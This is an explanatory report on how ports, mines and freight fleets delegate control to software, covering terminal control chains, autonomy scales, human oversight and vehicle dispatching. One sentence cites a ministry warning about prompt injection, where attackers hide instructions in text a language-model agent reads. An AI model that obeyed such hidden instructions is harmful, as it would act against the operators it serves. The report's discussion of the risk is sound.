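# Delegating control of ports, shipping and freight fleets to AI systems

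## How cargo moves and where machines now decide

At a port, a crane lifts a container off a ship, a vehicle carries it to a storage yard, a second crane stacks it, and some days later a lorry or a train takes it inland. Each handover requires decisions about which load goes next, where it goes, which machine carries it and whether the way is clear. Crane drivers, lorry drivers, ships' officers and office planners used to make nearly all of these decisions. Over the past two decades, the operators of ports, mines and fleets have passed a growing share of them to software, though the share varies widely between steps.

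Some of these operations are critical infrastructure: facilities and networks whose interruption seriously harms the public or the economy. Most harbours fall short of that. If a small one closes for a week, ships go to the next one along the coast. A handful of ports have grown too big for this remedy. Ships carry more than 80% of the world's traded goods by volume, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China seeks high-tech upper hand in industry carrying 80% of global trade*, and the traffic bunches. Six of the ten busiest container ports are in China, a transport ministry official said at a press briefing that China Daily reported. The busiest of all, Shanghai, handled 51.51 million TEU in 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Construction of Shanghai Port's largest automated container terminal in full swing* (2025). (A TEU, or twenty-foot equivalent unit, is the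 standard measure of container volume; a forty-foot container counts as two.)

That comes to about 140,000 TEU a day. The neighbouring port of Ningbo-Zhoushan handled about 108,000 a day over the first eleven months of the same year, according to figures in *China home to most automated terminals completed and under construction* (Han, 2025). It would have to more than double its throughput to handle Shanghai's cargo as well as its own. The same reasoning applies to corridors (the railways, roads and waterways that much of a region's cargo shares). An inland mine with one railway to one port has no second route.

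### One container, from ship to train

Decisions about a container begin before the ship arrives. Someone has to give the ship a berth. Someone also has to work out where each box sits on board, so that the ship stays stable and no box for the next port lies beneath one for a later port. Planners do this in the terminal operating system, the software that assigns berths, yard slots and the order of moves. How much of the planning the software does alone varies. The Chinese transport ministry's *智慧港口数智化技术指南（第一版）*, a technical guide to smart ports, sorts the available technologies into those ready for general use, those ready for demonstration projects and those that still need a breakthrough. The ministry puts automatic berth scheduling and automatic stowage planning in the middle group. (Its purpose is to promote the technology, so the grades express an official view of maturity and are no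 count of terminals that use it.)

A master, a pilot and tugs ordinarily bring a ship alongside its berth. People's Daily Online's *Smart vessels revolutionize port operations across China* reports that in February 2026 the autonomous container ship Zhifei berthed itself at Qingdao without pilot boats or tugs, and that a vacuum system with more than ten suction cups then secured it within 30 seconds. This is not yet routine, as the ministry still lists automatic mooring, including suction systems, among the unsolved problems.

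Cargo handling is less automated at the ship's side. Dockworkers release the rods that lash the containers down, and the ministry lists automatic lashing and unlashing among the technologies that still need a breakthrough. A quay crane then lifts the container. The ministry's guide treats most of the crane's movements as ready for automation anywhere: travelling along the quay, running the trolley in and out, hoisting, and setting the container down on the landward side. It explicitly excludes lifting hatch covers and picking up or setting down containers on the ship's side, probably because a moored ship moves with the swell and with each container removed. At Qingdao, people operate the quay cranes remotely and still make the control decisions.

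On the quay, workers remove the twist-locks, the steel fittings that join stacked containers at their corners, another job the ministry lists as unsolved. Cameras read each container's number and check for damage and broken seals, which tally clerks once did on foot. The ministry now considers this use of cameras ready for general use.

The container next goes onto an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless vehicle that carries containers inside a terminal. Central software assigns each AGV its container and route. Han reports that by January 2025 the manufacturer ZPMC had supplied 145 AGVs to serve 28 quay cranes, or about five per crane, at Yangshan phase IV, the large automated terminal in Shanghai. Many terminals still use drivers for this leg. The ministry rates driverless terminal vehicles as fit for demonstration, including in lanes shared with the terminal's own manned trucks,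 but says that sharing lanes with lorries from outside the port still needs a breakthrough. That ranking makes sense, since a terminal can train its own drivers to expect driverless traffic but can't train a haulier who comes twice a year.

The handover to software has gone furthest in the storage yard. Software chooses a slot for each container, and a yard crane travels there, lines itself up and lowers the container with nobody in the cab. At Tianjin one person monitors six yard cranes, a port employee says in CCTV News's *人工智能助力航运更“聪明”* (2026). The choice of slot matters because if a container leaves before the ones stacked on top of it, the crane has to move those first, and each extra lift takes time and earns nothing. Good stacking therefore depends on guessing when each container will leave.

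Most containers leave by lorry through a gate, where cameras identify the vehicle and the box, a scale weighs them and an electronic release lets them through. The driver is normally human. Other containers leave by train. On 29 July 2026 a 1,586-metre railway opened directly into the automated terminal at Xiamen, according to PortNews' *COSCO Shipping Ports opens China's first direct automated port-rail link* (2026). Lorries had previously taken boxes bound for the railway to a freight station about 20 kilometres away. Four automated gantry cranes now load the wagons. The system identifies the container and locates the wagon, and people can handle the lift remotely. A shared information platform coordinates ship arrivals, terminal work and train departures, so delays to ships and trains can be planned for together.

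### One load of ore, from pit to port

Iron ore is simpler to move than containers because it needs no twist-locks and no delivery address for each piece. At the pit, a rig drills a pattern of holes for explosives, increasingly without an operator aboard. A shovel, usually operated by a person, then fills a haul truck, which may drive itself. About 90% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia are autonomous, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026). The company fixes the routes beforehand, the trucks navigate the haul roads and junctions themselves, and staff watch from Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away. This is autonomous operation, in which a machine chooses and carries out its actions within set limits without a person's input at the time. Those limits are easier to set at a mine because the owner controls the roads,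 the traffic rules and who may enter, and can train everyone on site to behave as the system requires.

The truck tips its load, and a train takes the ore to the coast. At the port, a rotary car dumper clamps each wagon, turns it over and sets it back on the rails. A stacker builds the ore into piles. A reclaimer later digs it out onto conveyor belts, and a ship loader pours it into the hold, spreading it so that the ship stays level. The ministry regards all of these machines as ready for general use, with the reclaimer scanning the pile by laser and planning its own path. But at Huanghua, a bulk port in northern China, people control the reclaimers and car dumpers remotely, according to India Seatrade News. Han reports that the ore site at Yantai has no workers on it during unloading, but the operators may have moved to a control room and may still be making the decisions.

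These machines follow a plan that sets which pile goes to which ship, in what blend and on which tide. Software can propose a schedule from stocks, sailing dates, equipment loads and weather. The ministry classes this software, too, as a matter for demonstration projects. In both chains, machines have taken over repeated physical movements sooner than the planning that directs them.

### Four kinds of software

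Ministries, manufacturers and journalists call nearly all of this AI. The word covers four kinds of software that work differently and go wrong differently.

Fixed-rule control carries out steps that an engineer wrote in advance. The car dumper, for example, positions a wagon, clamps it, turns it and returns it. If a sensor signals that the clamp is open, the rule keeps the drum still. Such a system is easy to inspect, but it has no rule for situations the engineer left out.

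Optimisation software searches for the plan that best meets a stated goal within stated constraints. In berth planning, for example, ship *i* arrives at time *aᵢ*, starts unloading at *sᵢ* and has a weight *wᵢ* reflecting its priority. A simple version of the problem is to choose berths and starting times that minimise the total weighted wait, Σ *wᵢ*(*sᵢ* − *aᵢ*), while no two ships occupy the same stretch of quay at once. Suppose two ships arrive together at a single berth, one needing 10 hours and the other 30. Serving the shorter job first causes 10 ship-hours of waiting, and the reverse order causes 30. With equal weights, the shorter job therefore goes first, but the order reverses if the ship with the longer job has more than three times the weight of the other. The software does not learn from data here, and a person sets the weights as a commercial choice.

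Learned models take their behaviour from examples. Developers use camera images, for instance, to train software that reads container numbers, because nobody can write rules for every way rust can obscure them. The software is right most of the time, but its individual errors are hard to predict. Claims about such software need care. Yang Huaxiong, head of the transport ministry's water transport bureau, said in June 2026 that maintenance at automated terminals had moved from repairing faults to predicting them, according to China.com.cn's *中国发布丨我国已经建成自动化码头60座 设备控制系统等打破国外技术垄断* (2026). But the ministry's own guide lists predictive maintenance of large cranes among the technologies that still need a breakthrough.

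A language-model agent uses a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, to plan steps and carry them out with software tools. The ministry foresees agents that draw up berth plans, schedule production and manage maintenance, and puts them in its least mature group. It also warns of risks specific to them, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Some terminals already report using agents. In a text carried in Sina's *交通运输部首批"人工智能+交通运输"典型应用场景项目* (2026), Shanghai Pudong International Container Terminals, which runs a conventional terminal, describes one agent that monitors equipment and sends out fault alerts and another that supports production. The company does not name the underlying models, and they may not be language models, because the ministry's guide also uses the word "agent" for software that forecasts wear from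 physical models and trends. As the company describes them, its agents mostly monitor, forecast and send alerts rather than control cranes.

Real installations mix learned models with fixed rules. At a terminal gate, a learned model may read a lorry's number plate, and a fixed rule may then raise the barrier if the number matches a booking. If the model misreads a digit, the rule can let in the wrong lorry even though it works as designed.

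### How far adoption has gone

In mid-2024, 71 of the world's roughly 850 container terminals of relevant size (8.3%) were fully or partially automated, according to the online textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*. Automated terminals averaged 74.7 hectares, compared with 51.7 for all terminals. The textbook puts their share of total terminal area at 14.7%, but those averages imply about 12%. Its newer page, *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, lists 76 automated terminals (9.0%), and a companion page lists 77.

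Sources define "automated" differently. Under the usual convention, set out in Port Technology's *Container Terminal Automation* (2019), a semi-automated terminal has automated only the stacking in the yard, and a fully automated one has also automated the trip between quay and yard. Fifty of the 76 terminals are semi-automated. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Types of Automated Terminals* adds a third grade, "completely automated", for terminals whose quay cranes are automated or remotely controlled. A terminal can therefore earn the highest grade while people still steer its quay cranes from a control room. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, applied a stricter test in an earlier report. According to Freight News, it found 53 terminals automated to some degree, with about 4% of world capacity, but concluded that fully automated container terminals did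 not yet exist because none had completely automated its quay cranes. Grabbing containers at the ship's side is still the obstacle to full automation.

China counts by a different rule again. Its transport ministry reports 60 automated terminals and expects more than 90 by the end of 2030, according to China.com.cn. The examples Yang gave alongside the total include an ore terminal and a coal port. Xinhua's *China builds 60 automated container terminals, leads global smart port construction* (2025) described all 60 as container terminals, and CGTN's *Chinese ports get smarter with automation push* (2025) called an earlier total of 52 "fully automated ports". An older ministry count, in India Seatrade News' *China asserts leadership in global automation in port technology*, split 49 terminals into 21 for containers and 28 for dry bulk. If that proportion still holds, about 26 of the 60 handle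 containers. That would be roughly a third of the world total of 76, far below the 79% that counting all 60 would imply. China had nine automated container terminals in 2020, according to its State Council, so growth has still been quick.

The numbers for mine trucks are firmer. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) reports that the world had 3,832 autonomous haul trucks in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year before, with 2,090 of them in China and 1,024 in Australia. It also cites a forecast of nearly 5,000 by 2030, which looks low, since adding the same number of trucks the next year would have passed that total by July 2026. The Chinese supplier CiDi alone had shipped more than 1,900 by August 2026, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Even so, only about one in ten mining trucks in China runs without a driver.

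Nobody appears to publish a comparable world count for driverless lorries on public roads, and totals for "driverless trucks" can include vehicles that never leave a mine or a port, such as the 132 "intelligent transport robots" that move containers inside Tianjin's port terminals. Ships are at an even earlier stage. People's Daily Online names the Zhifei and a research vessel as Chinese ships that can navigate autonomously, and reports that some such ships are in regular commercial service, but doesn't give a number. Bulk carriers, tankers and container ships already commonly carry software that advises the officers on watch, who still make the decisions.

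## What it means to delegate control

An operator delegates control over a decision when it lets a system's output take effect without a person deciding at the time. For example, a mining company in Western Australia has delegated the decision of when a driverless ore truck pulls out at a junction. By contrast, a ship's officer who reads a recommended course off a screen still decides where the ship goes.

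The words "at the time" are needed because people always make some decisions earlier, such as when an engineer writes a rule or a manager sets a priority. If those decisions counted, no operator would ever have delegated anything. A decision can also "take effect" through other software or a person, as well as through machinery. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse system that decides to reorder goods. Other software or a clerk may then place the order, and in either case Herrmann wants someone to be able to review it first. Like the clerk, a terminal driver who goes wherever the screen in the cab directs is carrying out a system's decision. The terminal has delegated the choice of job, even though a person drives the vehicle.

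*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "delegation" broadly enough to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. It's better to keep these separate from the transfer of decisions, since a port can hand a decision to software and still have to answer for the result. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) discourages loose use of the word "control", partly because "the driver does not have control" can wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the vehicle.

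### Advice, remote operation and single movements

An AI system that only gives advice has not been delegated control, because a person still makes the decision. Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, described a hypothetical case to Arab News. On a Sunday, a model detects that a ship is sailing faster than usual and predicts that it will arrive about 10 hours early on Tuesday, when three ships will need the same berths and the yard will be nearly full. The system recommends moving one ship to another berth or asking one to slow down. The planner chooses what to do, with two days' notice.

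In remote operation, a person still makes the decisions, but from somewhere else. However, people in a control room may not be operating the vehicles. *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, distinguishes "remote driving", in which a person takes over tasks such as steering and braking, from "remote assistance", in which a person sends information or advice to a vehicle that can't work out how to proceed. The assisted vehicle still does its own driving.

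A single movement can be automated to different degrees. When a crane driver moves a lever and the electronics damp the swing of the load, the driver still chooses the movement, its timing and its end point, and the machine only smooths it. Once the software also determines when to start and whether the path is clear, the terminal has delegated control of the movement.

### Four layers and four questions

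Operators can delegate at four layers: planning, dispatch, motion and the safety stop. At each, it helps to ask who sets the goal, who can veto the output, how long the veto stays open and whether anyone can undo the action. In a highly automated container terminal the answers would typically look like this:

| Layer | Typical decision | Who sets the goal | Who can veto | How long the veto stays open | Can anyone undo it? |
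|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which berth a ship gets | Managers, through priorities | Planners | Hours or days | Yes, but at a rising cost as the ship approaches |
| Dispatch | Which vehicle fetches which container | The plan | Control-room staff | Seconds or minutes | Usually, by reassigning the vehicle |
| Motion | Path, speed, when to lower the load | The dispatched job | Remote operators | Seconds or less | A misplaced container, yes; a collision, no |
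| Safety stop | Whether to halt now | Engineers, in advance | Ordinarily nobody | No time at all | A needless stop, yes; a missed one, no |

Planning, dispatch and motion can be delegated separately. A terminal can let software plan and dispatch everything while people steer every crane, and a mine can have people plan and dispatch while software steers the machines. But the plan sets the goal for dispatch, and the dispatched job sets the goal for motion, so the terminal's crane drivers fully control how a container moves but have no say in whether it should.

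Delegation is easiest to defend for safety stops, because people react too slowly to approve each one and a needless halt usually does less harm than a collision. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, likewise reserve full automation for routine work and for physical reactions that people are too slow to perform, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds. Operators normally keep a manual stop as well. According to ABB, which makes crane control systems, the manual stop is the factor that limits how far away a control room can be, because the stop command has to reach the crane quickly and at all times, which is easier to guarantee on a terminal's own network.

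### What scales of autonomy leave out

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, sets out the best-known early scale for dividing control between a person and a computer. At level 1 of 10, the person does the whole job. Over the next few levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 up, it acts without consulting the person first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person.

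Delegation begins between levels 5 and 6, where a person's silence starts to count as consent. A single number cannot describe a port, because one terminal might be at level 8 for dispatch, level 3 for berths and level 1 for lashing. The scale also leaves out who set the goal and whether anyone can reverse the action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading software agents by risk, credits Parasuraman and colleagues with refining the scale into a model of types as well as levels of automation, which partly solves the problem of using a single number.

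SAE International's levels of automation for road vehicles run from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, a human driver performs part of the driving and supervises the rest. At level 3, the system does all of the driving within its operating limits (the places, weather, traffic and other conditions in which it may work), but a person must be ready to take over within seconds of a request. A level 4 system doesn't need this person because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the operating limits.

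These levels describe little beyond the motion layer. SAE International excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination from the driving task, though it notes that fleet operators may automate those too. It also excludes standalone emergency braking from the levels, because the intervention is momentary. The levels record what the manufacturer intended, so a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a level 3 vehicle still counts as the one ready to take over. That is reasonable in a vocabulary, but it means that a vehicle's level can't be relied on as a description of what happens on the road.

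*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies language-model agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer has activity logs and an off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each step. But the "user" may itself be an AI system, so an agent that obeys another agent's every order counts as having the lowest level of autonomy even if no person has decided anything.

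Sharma and Pursiainen describe modes of oversight rather than ranked levels. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. They add a mode with no routine human role and one in which people set the goals and limits. They expect infrastructure operators to run several modes at once, which fits ports better than a single level does. But this approach still assumes that the person who approves an action has actually considered it.

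### Three hard cases

The quay cranes that Liebherr was to supply to Duqm, in Oman, have no cabin. Automation handles most of each cycle, and a remote operator has to step in only below a set height, according to Port Strategy (2022). Port Technology's *The Fixed Cabin concept* describes a similar split on cranes with ABB's controls, where the crane lands containers on the quay automatically and the driver performs every landing on the ship. In such a lift, the terminal leaves the motion above the set height to automation and keeps control below it, so whoever sets the height decides how much the terminal delegates. The share of time under automation is a poor measure of how much control the terminal has delegated, because the last few metres over a moving ship need the most judgement.

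Delegating control can change how many machines one person supervises. ABB says that one person can supervise around 25 automated stacking cranes, but that a quay crane usually needs its own operator because so much of the work is still manual. In May 2026 it introduced a system to automate more of the work over the ship, so that operators can supervise several quay cranes (ABB, 2026). In practice, someone supervising 25 cranes attends to those that raise an exception, so the software largely determines what the operator sees. Even if the operator divided their time equally, each crane would get only 2.4 minutes an hour. The operator may have the same right to stop any crane as before, but is much less likely to notice that a particular one needs stopping.

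If a planner approves an AI system's berth plan every day without checking it, the terminal has delegated the planning to the system. Formally, this is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer carries out its chosen action only if a human approves. But an approval is a decision only if it depends on what is in the plan, and a planner who doesn't check would approve a bad plan just as readily.

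The approval rate doesn't show whether a planner is checking the plans carefully. Suppose one plan in 200 contains a serious error and the planner has approved 400 in a row. A careful planner should have rejected about two, but there is a 13% chance that none of the 400 was bad (0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Park wants ports to measure how often staff override recommendations. This is useful, but a low figure could mean either that the software is excellent or that staff are inattentive. A better test is to slip a few faulty plans into a training system and see who catches them.

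A planner can check that a plan is safe but can't tell by inspection whether it is the best one. Park points out that 20 waiting ships can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Park's example of a safety check is an experienced planner who knows that a ship with hazardous cargo shouldn't berth beside certain others, a rule that may not be written down anywhere. If the planner stops checking, the decision is made without that knowledge, and the software has nothing to replace it with. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring a justification when uncertainty is high, though they warn that people who receive too many requests start approving by habit.

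A terminal has not delegated control if its software only advises and its planners read every plan and reject some of them. But it can still lose control if everyone who could draw up a plan by hand retires and traffic grows beyond what a newcomer could manage. The planners could then reject any particular plan, but they could only ask the software for another. They would still control each decision, but could no longer choose to stop relying on the software. As Tomašev and colleagues describe, this happens because routine tasks, on which beginners used to learn, go to the software first. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, requires that people be able to take back any delegated job, on the ground that organisations under pressure to produce keep delegating more. A terminal could test whether it can still manage without the software by planning one quiet day a month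 by hand.

In each of these cases, someone can have formal authority without actual control. Formal authority is the right, under a law, contract or procedure, to make a decision or veto it. Actual control is the ability to notice what is happening, judge it and change the outcome in time. Someone can also have actual control without formal authority. An engineer who adjusts the height at which control of a crane passes to its operator may have no authority over any lift and yet affect all of them. Formal authority without actual control still has some value, since a planner who approves plans by habit may start to scrutinise them when ships are visibly queuing offshore, but it does little against an error that nobody can see on the day.

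### The argument for delegation and the argument against

The general argument for delegation runs as follows:

1. Some decisions in cargo handling come too fast, or with too many options, for people to make them well.
2. Within its operating limits, a well-tested system makes those decisions at least as well as people do.
3. When it cannot continue normally, the system detects this and enters a fallback state, such as stopping, that does little harm.
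4. Requiring a person's decision each time would cost more in delay, labour and human error than it would save in damage.
5. Operators should therefore delegate those decisions.

The quintillions of possible berthing orders support premise 1 less than they seem to, because planners need only a good order, not the best one. A fair test would have planners and software schedule the same weeks of traffic, and compare the waiting times. For premise 2, Park proposes tracking waiting times, crane productivity and safety incidents against a baseline that allows for traffic and season. The existing record is mixed. In *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), some port stakeholders credited automation with better safety and efficiency, but one port's automated equipment worked more slowly than conventional equipment. Testing premise 3 would mean deliberately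 causing faults, such as cutting the network or blinding a sensor, and recording whether the machine stops and what it blocks when it does. To test premise 4, a terminal could run the same job with approval and with supervision only, counting the errors people prevent and those they introduce. Feng and colleagues accept that human involvement can make results worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

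The general argument against starts from rarer events:

1. Ports and freight routes sometimes meet conditions that no designer foresaw.
2. In those conditions a system may act wrongly, or fail to act, without giving any sign of it.
3. People can do better then, if they are attentive and in practice.
4. Delegation makes them less attentive and less practised.
5. At critical infrastructure the harm spreads well beyond the operator, and some of it is permanent.
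6. Operators should therefore keep people deciding wherever an error could spread widely or could not be undone, even if the system does better on ordinary days.

Incident records could test premises 1 and 2 if investigators noted whether the design had covered the situation and whether the system raised an alarm. Sharma and Pursiainen defend both premises, mostly by reasoning from research on crises. They also concede that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis, which weakens premise 3. Drills could test premises 3 and 4 by giving the same emergency to operators who still handle cranes by hand every week and to operators who only watch. Research on supervision in other industries is also relevant to both. Premise 5 depends on how much real stoppages have harmed the customers and towns around a port, as well as its owner.

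Both arguments could be sound, since one is mainly about ordinary days and the other about rare ones. They conflict most at the planning layer. A planner has hours to object, so asking for approval has few drawbacks, and premise 4 of the argument for delegation is at its weakest. But the planner can't tell a good plan from the best one, so a general request for approval achieves little. A narrower question would be more useful, such as whether any two ships are unsafe side by side or whether the priorities are still the ones the port wants.

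## How an automated container terminal is controlled

In an automated container terminal, separate systems handle planning, dispatch, motion and the safety stop. The terminal operating system plans the moves, and the equipment control system turns them into routes and commands for particular cranes and vehicles. A controller on each machine operates its motors and brakes, and a safety circuit can stop the machine whatever the other systems are doing. These systems often come from different companies. At Yangshan phase IV in Shanghai, the port group developed the terminal operating system and the crane maker ZPMC developed the equipment control system, according to *World's largest fully automated terminal opens*.

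### One container through the control chain

Before a ship arrives, the shipping line sends the terminal a list of the containers on board, with each one's number, size, weight, destination and position. The terminal operating system uses the list to choose yard slots and set the order in which the quay cranes lift the containers. A terminal operator says in China Daily's *Container port in Xiamen model for automated operations* (2026) that the system at Xiamen generates the plan and issues instructions before the ship berths.

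The plan may specify only that a container goes from the ship to a certain block in the yard, not which vehicle carries it. *Terminal Automation Topology according to IEC 62264 (ISA-95)* (2025), a white paper from TIC 4.0, an association of terminal operators and suppliers, splits the next stage into scheduling and dispatching. Scheduling turns the plan into lists of jobs with times. Dispatching picks a machine for each job if the schedule has not already done so, checks that the machine can do it, and reports when the job is finished or has gone wrong. Terminals differ in which software does each task, and TIC 4.0 deliberately leaves that choice to them.

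The equipment control system works out a route and sends it to the vehicle, which reports back its position and any faults. The onboard controller keeps comparing the vehicle's measured position with the route and corrects the steering and speed. When the yard crane has set the container down, a completion message goes back to the terminal operating system, which records the new slot. Every later move of that container depends on this record, because nobody walks through an automated yard to check where containers are.

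A terminal also has to settle how far a lower system may depart from its instructions. TIC 4.0 suggests labelling some items as decisions, which only the issuing function can change, and others as proposals, which a later function can change if it reports doing so. When a quay crane falls behind, dispatching can move a job to the next crane along if the choice of crane was a proposal, but the job has to wait for a new schedule if it was a decision. The industry has not yet agreed on these labels. TIC 4.0 also points out that firewalls often stop planning software from communicating directly with operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. This helps protect the cranes but makes errors harder to resolve.

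Safety circuits work separately from this chain. An emergency-stop button, a bumper or an open gate in the fence cuts the power or applies the brakes through its own hardware, so a mistake in the plan can't switch the protection off. The circuit only stops the machine, so someone still has to find the cause and restart the machine.

### Finding a machine's position

The AGVs at Altenwerder, in Hamburg, locate themselves using transponders, small radio tags in the ground at known positions. Yangshan's vehicles use more than 60,000 magnetic nails in the pavement, according to ChinAfrica. Between markers, a vehicle can estimate its position from how far its wheels have turned. Markers work in fog and under cranes, but moving a lane may require digging up the ground.

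Li explains in *5G Smart Port Project at Guangzhou Port* that the port chose to replace magnetic nails with Beidou, China's satellite navigation system, partly to make the vehicles' operating area more flexible. Steel cranes and tall stacks can block or reflect satellite signals, so vehicles that rely on satellites usually need other sensors too. One is lidar, which measures the distance to surrounding objects by timing laser pulses. Cranes also use lidar. AMLab, a supplier profiled in Port Technology International's *Port Automation Horizons* (2025), combines it with cameras to guide the spreader, the frame that grips a container.

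A machine's reported position is slightly out of date by the time another machine receives it. Li gives a control delay of less than 30 milliseconds for Guangzhou's automated equipment. A vehicle travelling at 3.6 metres a second moves about 11 centimetres in 30 milliseconds, which matters when a crane has to land a container on the vehicle.

### From Rotterdam to Tianjin

The ECT Delta terminal in Rotterdam, which opened in 1993, was the first to combine driverless vehicles with automated yard cranes. People still drove the quay cranes and lashed the containers.

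Altenwerder, which opened in 2001, split the quay crane's work between two trolleys. A driver in the main trolley lifts the container from the ship to a platform on the crane, where a worker removes the twist-locks. A second, automatic trolley then lowers it onto an AGV. This lets the driver start on the next container without waiting for a vehicle to line up below, and keeps the worker off the vehicles' roads. In the yard, two cranes of different sizes share each block, and the smaller can pass beneath the larger. One can serve the AGVs while the other serves lorries at the far end. People still control the final lift onto the lorry remotely, and they drive the rail cranes.

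Yangshan phase IV, which opened in 2017, applied a similar division of work on a much larger scale and moved the crane drivers into a control room. It now has 29 quay cranes, 121 yard cranes and 155 AGVs under central dispatch, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026). An operator lifts each container with a pair of joysticks, and automated machines take over from the transfer platform. People still have to release the lashings on the ships, so a manager's statement to ChinAfrica that the terminal needs no employees on the ground can only apply to the automated zone. Operators also still work at night, and Lin-gang Special Area's *Yangshan Deep-Water Port boosts efficiency with remote operations* describes them working around the clock through the Spring Festival holiday.

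Qingdao opened its automated terminal in the same year. Its AGVs recharge their batteries while they work, which saves them trips to a battery-changing station.

Tianjin's newer terminal uses Beidou satellite navigation, a 5G network and driverless "transport robots" instead of vehicles that follow markers in the ground. Yan (2026), in *Tianjin container terminal embraces AI, green tech*, calls its loading and unloading "fully automated and unmanned". But the transport ministry still regards automating ship-side lifts as an unsolved problem, so "unmanned" may mean only that no one sits in the crane's cab.

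In all of these designs, people handle the cases that the sensors can't resolve. The supplier Visy lists typical ones in Port Technology International's *Turning Legacy into Advantage* (2026): a container number that the cameras can't read, a container that doesn't match the ship's loading plan, the wrong vehicle under the crane, or damage beyond an agreed limit. Visy's software passes these cases to a remote operator.

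### Which vehicle takes which container

Sending the nearest free vehicle to each job can make total travel time longer than necessary. Suppose vehicle 1 is 2 minutes from job A and 3 minutes from job B, while vehicle 2 is 3 minutes from A and 8 minutes from B. A dispatcher who starts with job A and sends the nearest vehicle uses vehicle 1, which leaves vehicle 2 to take job B, for a total of 2 + 8 = 10 minutes. Sending vehicle 1 to B and vehicle 2 to A takes 3 + 3 = 6 minutes. The second plan is better, even though vehicle 2 is farther from A, because it avoids vehicle 2's 8-minute trip to B.

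Assigning vehicles to jobs is an optimisation problem, like berth planning. The software minimises the total travel time, Σ *cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ*, where *cᵢⱼ* is the time vehicle *i* needs to reach job *j*, and *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if it takes that job and 0 if it doesn't. Each job must get one vehicle, and no vehicle can take more than one job. Ten vehicles and ten jobs allow about 3.6 million assignments, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly without trying them all.

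Real dispatching also has to meet the quay crane's timetable, because a late vehicle keeps the crane waiting and an early one gets in the way on the quay. *Dispatching Automated Guided Vehicles in a Container Terminal* (Cheng, Sen and colleagues, 2003) compared two dispatching methods on a simulated terminal with 16 quay cranes, based on one in Singapore. A greedy method assigned vehicles one job at a time, while a network-flow method planned the assignments for all upcoming jobs together. With 60 vehicles, the terminal handled 66.3 containers an hour under the greedy method and 72.7 under the network-flow method, an increase of about 10%.

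The gain comes from sharing vehicles among cranes. Cheng and colleagues prove that the greedy method does just as well for a single crane that is only loading or only unloading. Their model assumes that a yard crane is always ready, so the gain could be smaller in a terminal where vehicles queue in the yard. Delays soon make the forecasts wrong, so the software has to replan after every four jobs at each crane.

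Extra vehicles help only up to a point. When Cheng and colleagues went from 60 vehicles to 80, hourly throughput under the better method fell to 71.2 containers and ships stayed about 2% longer, which they attribute to congestion. But the total handled over four simulated days rose from 21,471 containers to 22,825, so the last 20 vehicles added little but did not clearly do harm. That total is about 238 containers an hour, so the hourly figure can't be for the whole terminal and may be an average per ship.

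### How two vehicles block each other

Vehicles must reach their jobs without colliding. Commonly, each vehicle reserves the stretch of road ahead of it, and the control system closes that stretch to all others. In the Singapore model, the roads are divided into zones at least as long as a vehicle's stopping distance, and each zone can hold only one vehicle at a time.

This prevents collisions but can bring traffic to a standstill. If vehicle 1 is on segment P and needs segment Q, while vehicle 2 is on Q and needs P, each holds its segment until it can move on, so neither ever moves. This situation is called a deadlock, and it can also happen when four vehicles at a junction form a ring, each waiting for the one in front.

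A deadlock occurs only when four conditions hold at once: only one vehicle can use a segment at a time, each vehicle keeps its segment while it waits for another, nothing can take the segment away from it, and the waiting vehicles form a closed loop. Removing any one condition prevents deadlock. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives the example of one-way lanes, which prevent head-on deadlocks. If a deadlock has already happened, the controller usually has to make one vehicle abandon its job and move out of the way.

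Reservation also prevents the deadlock if a vehicle must reserve both P and Q before it enters either. Once vehicle 1 has both, vehicle 2 waits clear of them or takes another route. *Dynamic Routing of Automated Guided Vehicles in Real-time* (Gawrilow, Köhler and colleagues, 2007) adds times to the reservations. If each segment takes 10 seconds to cross, the software can reserve both for vehicle 1 from 0 to 20 seconds, then find the quickest route for vehicle 2 using the times when segments are still free. It also blocks any neighbouring lanes that the vehicle's body would overlap.

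Gawrilow and colleagues tested this method on Altenwerder's road network, which has about 10,000 lane segments, not counting curves. Computing a route took a few hundredths of a second on average and always less than half a second. The method also predicts when each vehicle will arrive, which helps whoever plans the next job. They report that it outperformed a system that reserves only the next stretch, but they keep the figures confidential.

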